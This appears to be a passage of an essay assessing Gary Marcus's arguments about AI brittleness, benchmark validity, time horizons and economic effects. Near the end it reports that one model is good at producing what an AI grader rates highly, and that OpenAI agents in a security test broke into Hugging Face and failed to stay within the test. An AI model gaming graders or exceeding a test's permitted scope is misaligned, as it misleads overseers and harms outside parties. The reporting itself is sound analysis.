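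Marcus also rejects the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and he argue that such claims mistake high benchmark scores for real-world flexibility. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* how that confusion can arise. A model may answer by adapting similar text from its training data, or it may use a shortcut. One network that seemed to recognise skin cancer was relying on the rulers in the photographs, because doctors had included rulers more often when photographing cancerous growths than harmless ones.

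Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). His objection concerns what the method can eventually achieve, so someone could accept every recent test score and still agree with him.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability study, compare AI with electricity and the internet in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, because organisations need time to find uses for a new technology, reorganise their work around it and make it safe enough. That argument could hold even if test scores kept rising quickly.

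The developers make much stronger claims. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying at Astra's launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to around that time, and perhaps to Astra itself. On a podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, restated his older hypothesis that clever new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and the amount of training. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. Such a scenario requires AI to be good enough at AI research, but not dependable at everything. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months.

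### Which systems fail, and under which changes

Premise 1 is true if it means that, for each kind of system, researchers have found some harmless change that causes failures. Invisible changes to a photograph still mislead commercial models, and a ring of stones still defeats KataGo. The premise is false if it means that the systems generally fail whenever something changes. Rewording a question lowers the scores of the strongest language models by only a few points, and part of that drop comes from rewordings that damaged the question.

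A claim about brittleness needs to specify which system and which change in the input it concerns. A critic who cites a 2023 result about prompt layouts as evidence about a 2026 model has not done this, and neither has a developer who answers a question about hostile inputs with a score on ordinary ones.

### What a failure shows about ability

Premise 2 moves from what a system does to what it is able to do. Firestone (2020) warns in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that this step often fails. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to show that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the correct form. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They apparently know that things fall, and drop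 toys because they can't yet control their hands.

Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm that an ability is missing. A chimpanzee raised among English speakers doesn't learn to speak, but its vocal tract may be the obstacle. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, even though signing removed the obstacle.

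Firestone proposes similar tests for machines. Researchers can give a machine human limits, give people a machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one example, researchers tested whether people and neural networks could recognise an object in a small patch of a photograph, using patches chosen to suit people. People's accuracy collapsed when the patch shrank below a certain size, while the networks' accuracy fell gradually, which seemed to show a deep difference. When another team chose patches to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy also collapsed suddenly.

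Firestone does accept one failure as evidence of a missing ability. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine performed at about chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network still did no better than chance after a million. Limited visual acuity, unfamiliar labels or an unfair choice of pictures couldn't explain the result. But the failure doesn't extend to all deep learning. The best models now solve over 90% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, many of which depend on comparing shapes, although models usually receive the grids as text.

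#### People and altered images

Adversarial examples are the obvious evidence for premise 2, because a network that calls a cat a dog after an invisible change to the image doesn't seem to know what cats look like. Firestone points out that the comparison with people is often unfair. Some of the changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so people never receive them. Elsayed and colleagues made changes that fooled networks even when the images first passed through a simulated human retina. The altered cat images had features that looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the images briefly tended to call them dogs.

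People also have more freedom in how they answer. A network trained on ImageNet must choose one of its thousand labels, even for a pattern of bars and swirls. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) gave people such patterns and a short list of labels, and the participants' choices matched the network's more often than chance. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and varied a lot from person to person and from image to image. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on features such as colour. With better-chosen images and labels, agreement dropped almost to chance.

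Most of those images looked strange to begin with, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used ordinary photographs with small changes. In three of its experiments, each with almost 400 participants, people viewed two altered copies of one photograph for as long as they liked and were asked, for example, which looked more catlike. They picked the copy that the networks also rated as more catlike more often than chance, but only by a few percentage points. The effect is real but far too small to make anyone mistake one object for another.

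Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They altered animal photographs using either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animals. Changes designed with the ordinary network hardly affected their answers, but changes of the same overall size designed with the adversarially trained one led them to name a different animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers chose a specific wrong answer in advance, people gave it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance.

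Spread evenly over the picture, the largest of these changes would move every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255, compared with the usual laboratory limit of 8. Some of the pictures had arguably become pictures of another animal, as had some of the attacked images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues. It also took changes about twice as strong to affect people as to affect the robust networks.

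The two experiments identify the difference between people and ordinary networks fairly precisely. Ordinary networks rely on faint patterns that barely influence people, while adversarial training pushes a network towards features that people also use. An ordinary network can still recognise cats in photographs it has never seen, so its score accurately measures its performance on ordinary photographs. But it is a mistake to assume that the network recognises cats the way a person would, and will therefore fail only where a person would.

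#### Sorting the failures

Firestone's method tests premise 2 by removing the suspected obstacle and checking whether the failure disappears. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply once it could keep its reasoning between moves, so the harness had caused most of the shortfall. A small Llama model that scored below chance when quotation marks surrounded the question probably still had the knowledge but failed to follow the answer format. By contrast, a pneumonia network that has learned to recognise the hospital has no hidden skill at reading lungs that a better test could reveal. KataGo falls between these cases, because it can plainly capture stones but extra training has not made it reliable at handling rings.

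Premise 2 is therefore true of shortcuts but false of many format and memory failures. This is more reassuring to scientists than to buyers. An agent that can apply an airline's refund rules correctly, but misapplies them when a customer misspells a word, will still cost the airline money. Buyers therefore have reason to care about an agent's performance even when it has the underlying competence.

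*Against credulous AI hype* also gives a more general reason to doubt what scores mean. Psychologists who design a test of, say, anxiety check whether its results agree with other evidence of anxiety. The paper argues that few developers of AI benchmarks do this, and that most choose tasks they hope are related to the ability in question. This objection supports premise 2 better than a list of odd failures does, because it applies even when nobody has found a failure yet. But it doesn't show how much scores on an unchecked benchmark mislead, or that every score is too high. Faulty questions on SWE-bench Verified, for example, held scores down for months.

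### Comparison with human error

Critics of AI often compare a machine's worst moments with a person's best. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of human competence. He observes that researchers are very sceptical about machines' performance but rarely examine the human standard as sceptically.

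Several results look different when compared with actual human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average person would score below 50% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. People mislabelled thousands of ImageNet pictures, and radiologists disagree about X-rays. Veerabadran and colleagues note that networks trained on more data now handle some kinds of image noise better than people do, unlike earlier networks, but that people and networks still make systematically different mistakes.

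Those differences matter even when the error rates are equal. Suppose 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a new kind of form. About 10 will misread it, and the chance that more than 25 do is tiny. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model do the job, and the model has the same 1% chance of misreading the form. Because all the copies read it the same way, there is a 99% chance that none misreads it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of errors is 10 in both cases, but an office that can handle 10 errors may not be able to handle 1,000 at once.

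Shared errors are also easier to correct, since engineers can repair every copy at once, whereas clerks have to be retrained one by one. But people know a lot about how other people fail. Employers expect tired staff to make mistakes at night, so they adjust shifts and require second signatures. Such precautions for AI are much newer, and it is hard to plan for a failure that no person would make. A machine that matches the average human error rate can therefore still be the riskier choice.

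### Whose skill it is

Language models learn from text, example answers and tests that people wrote, but a model's skill can still be its own. A surgeon learns from teachers and textbooks too, yet patients judge her by what she can do without her teachers, and the same standard suits software. If a system handles new cases without help from the people who supplied its examples, the skill is its own in any sense that matters to a user. But if it only reproduces a program fix that it saw in training, premise 3 is right and the credit belongs to whoever wrote the fix.

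Teaching a model also differs from teaching a person because the result can be copied. Many years of training produce one surgeon, while a model that took a great deal of expert time to train can run on as many computers as are available. Past labour is therefore a poor objection to a model that people use billions of times. The objection applies in full only to the human help that each use still needs.

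This reply is incomplete, because developers have to repeat the teaching for each new field. In *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay from about 2022, Narayanan and Kapoor describe data scientists working on car loans who struggled even to decide what their system should predict. An expert in the field had to help define the problem before anyone could label an example. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that developers treat such experts only as labellers. Copying a finished model spreads the teaching effort over more loans of the same kind, but someone still has to define the problem for hospital admissions or child welfare.

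Premise 3 therefore matters more for forecasts than for judging present ability. People who expect AI to move into every occupation soon have to allow for the human preparation each one requires, and those who expect AI to speed up its own development have to consider whether the need for experts' time would slow it. Developers are paying experts rapidly growing sums, which suggests they still need this help, though checkable tasks and practice environments may reduce that need.

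#### The software around the model

Marcus has lately stressed another kind of built-in work. In a November 2026 interview, described in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he said that companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming since late 2023 but let the public believe that they are simply enlarging the models. He blamed the pride of people who had bet everything on neural networks, and said that it is easier to raise money with a simple story.

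Infobae's column reports that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, which ran to more than 500,000 lines. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple cycle in which the model requests an action, the program carries it out, and the cycle repeats. But a line count doesn't measure which part contributes the skill. The columnist says this infrastructure, called the harness, handles permissions, tools and memory and contains no knowledge of the subject of the work.

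Comparisons that hold the harness fixed are more informative. On ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the gain can't have come from the harness. Better memory features then raised the score much further, so both the model and the harness clearly matter. This counts against Amodei's hypothesis if he meant that developers need only larger training runs. The harness's contribution still counts as progress, because a harness is software that developers can copy as easily as the model.

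Marcus thinks these hybrids vindicate neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He has argued for it for years and deserves some credit. But he also told his interviewer that symbolic AI is just computer programming. Under a definition that broad, nearly any AI product would confirm his prediction.

One of Marcus's own examples also counts against premise 3. To solve the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote itself compact notes that recorded the lengths of moving parts and what each control did. Marcus called it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of this sort. But the network wrote those symbols without a programmer, so the result supports his theory of intelligence while counting against the claim that people are doing the work.

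### Whether the weaknesses are shrinking

The argument now depends on premise 4, and the evidence on it differs by weakness. Defences against altered images have barely improved since 2024, and the measured reliability of agents has risen much more slowly than their accuracy. But the strongest models can now largely handle the irrelevant sentences and odd layouts that caused earlier models to fail. The evidence on human help is also mixed. OpenAI estimates that agents now finish far more of its long research tasks unaided, but spending on expert data has risen sharply.

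METR's time horizons allow a more exact test, because they measure the same agents at two levels of success. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected in May 2026 that METR's best-known graph uses a success threshold of only 50% and so doesn't address reliability at all. He conceded that the 80% version, though it shows much lower performance, has "the same general shape". If both horizons grow at the same rate, as METR also reports, then requiring more reliability delays when agents can do a given task but doesn't slow the trend.

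The delay is the number of doublings needed to close the gap multiplied by the doubling time. This table uses METR's doubling time of 89 days and the ratios given earlier between horizons at different success rates.

| Required success rate and source of the ratio | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1/4 | 2 | 6 months |
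| 80%, measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | 1/11 | 3.4 | 10 months |
| 99%, constant failure rate | 1/70 | 6.1 | 18 months |
| 99%, falling failure rate | 1/1,400 | 10.5 | 31 months |

If the trend continues, requiring 99% success adds a delay of between one and a half and two and a half years. That matters a lot to a business planning for next spring, but might hardly matter to someone forecasting the next decade. The last two rows are much less certain, because nobody has measured a 99% horizon or shown that it grows as fast as the others. Marcus makes this point too, and it is the best defence of premise 4. If the last few failures come from something that training doesn't fix, the 99% horizon could stay short while the 50% horizon keeps doubling.

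He also warns against assuming that any doubling will continue. A baby may double its weight in four months, but it won't keep growing at that rate. Chips and energy may run short, and methods that work where software can check the answer may not work on less formal problems. The warning is sound, but he doesn't say when the doubling will stop. The same warning would have been just as sound in 2024, before METR's time horizons doubled many more times.

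#### The record of predicted limits

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus wrote that deep learning might well be approaching a wall, as he had expected since 2012. He had good evidence of brittleness. A program that played the video game Breakout at a high level failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In a test of reading comprehension, adding a distracting sentence to each passage cut the average accuracy of 16 models from 75% to 36%. Marcus also said that deep learning had no way to learn an idea from a spoken or written definition. People, by contrast, immediately understand his invented word "schmister" when told that it means a sister between the ages of 10 and 21.

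Later models overcame two of these limits. The strongest ones can handle irrelevant sentences, and GPT-5.4 could apply a strange decoding rule it had just read in the prompt. KataGo's weakness with rings is similar to the Breakout failure, and it persists. Marcus did qualify each of these weaknesses with "thus far" in its heading, and he proposed supplementing deep learning rather than abandoning it.

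In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep learning is hitting a wall". He now says it was about the limits of pure scaling. In February 2025 Benjamin Todd, in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, accused him of citing limits that current models had already overcome. Todd pointed to reasoning models, which do better on such tasks because they can check their own work. Todd agreed that scaling would eventually stop yielding improvements but thought it clearly hadn't yet.

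In May 2026, Marcus guessed that Claude Mythos would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid online work. A forecast like this is more useful than the claim that deep learning is hitting a wall, because both sides can agree beforehand on what result would prove it wrong.

AI's record makes it unwise to bet that it will never do a particular task, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue against dismissing all doubts. Many deep learning researchers were told for decades that neural networks couldn't do one thing or another, proved the sceptics wrong, and came to expect the same outcome every time. The earlier obstacles were technical, while the later ones also involve institutions, the consequences of failure and the variety of real-world conditions.

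Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the world was still waiting for self-driving cars. By early 2026, Waymo was running a large driverless taxi service, though with remote assistants on duty. This shows that driverless taxis are possible, but Waymo's history also fits rather well with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that products often need five or ten years after a successful prototype and that the last 10% is 90% of the effort.

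Recent benchmark results also suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). This is a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow gains, including those of experts. It is less useful against premise 4, which is that scores are rising fast but reliability is lagging behind, because experts who underestimated benchmark scores may not have underestimated reliability.

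### Slow economic effects

Brittleness is a better reason to expect uneven adoption than slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that machine learning spread early in online advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, and that the same practices are poorly suited to hospitals and cars. Brittle systems can spread quickly wherever people can ignore or easily correct their errors, while even a perfectly dependable system could spread slowly if companies had to rewrite contracts, retrain staff and wait for regulators. Anyone who predicts slow economic effects therefore needs evidence about organisations as well as models.

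Marcus (2026) draws a more direct connection in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, linking unreliability to studies that find little return on investment and to companies that rehired people after making big claims about AI. He allows that the systems may be improving, but perhaps not fast enough to justify the trillions invested. He also cites falling share prices, such as a 29% drop for the chipmaker Nvidia over six months.

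Those prices are weak evidence about what the models can do. Marcus attributes low profits to expensive training and to price wars between companies with very similar products. Both would hurt a company even if its model never made a mistake. Nvidia had also just changed its leadership. Marcus admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected, which is another reason not to treat the stock market as a test of either side's view of AI.

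### Capable, unreliable and more dangerous

Marcus thinks AI can be dangerous even if it is less able than its makers claim. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he accuses the leading laboratories of doing something irreversible and incredibly dangerous without public consent, although he does not worry much about human extinction. The present harms he lists in *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (2026) include faked pornography, phishing, disinformation and a wave of hacks in October 2026, none of which requires a dependable system.

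A third position treats the mixture of skill and unreliability as a danger in itself. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review from November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent and very unwise. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. He calls this a nightmare combination at a time when developers are handing AI research over to AI. He bases this judgement on his own use and other people's reports, not on a controlled test. According to METR's investigation, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in took considerable skill, but the agents also failed to stay within the test.

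The danger arises partly because people trust a system with more as it improves. Expected harm is roughly the number of tasks, multiplied by the chance of failure and the damage per failure. If the failure rate halves while people give the system ten times as many tasks of the same kind, expected harm rises fivefold. It rises further if they also let the system make payments instead of just drafting emails. A system that failed half the time would be safer in this respect, because people would not give it unsupervised access to a bank account.

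A criminal can also get around a system's unreliability by retrying, since he needs it to work only once, while a hospital needs it to work every time. Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar is fair when a company wants to replace an employee, but a company defending its network can take no reassurance from it.

Unreliability does offer some protection when a harmful project has many steps that must all succeed. An agent that has a 90% chance of success at each of 20 steps and cannot recover from a mistake completes the project only 12% of the time. An attacker whose first error raises an alarm has the same difficulty. The protection weakens as agents learn to detect and repair their own errors, which developers are trying to teach them to do for honest work. The third position is thus most convincing about misuse and accidents, and less convincing about long, secret schemes by an AI system,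 which would require the reliability that present agents lack.

### The version that survives

Without the overstatements, premise 1 is that present systems fail under some changes that people handle easily, and that their makers often can't tell in advance which changes those are. Premise 2 is that a score is evidence of what a system can do under the conditions of the test, and much weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Premise 3 is that when people help while a system runs, the people and the system produce the result together. These versions support the conclusion that anyone who argues from a high score that a system can do a job unsupervised is claiming more than the score shows. The argument applies to a model that scores 99% as well as to one that scores 60%, and it doesn't depend on progress being slow.

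The original conclusion, about speed, doesn't follow. Premise 4 is true of resistance to attackers and, on present evidence, of agents' ability to identify their own failures. It appears false of harmless rewording and of the step from 50% to 80% success. Nobody knows whether it holds for success rates of 99% and above, where the two sides disagree most about the future. If measurements over several generations of models showed the 99% horizon doubling as fast as the 50% horizon, premise 4 would lose most of its remaining force. Marcus would have the evidence his argument now lacks if the 99% horizon hardly moved while the 50% horizon kept doubling.
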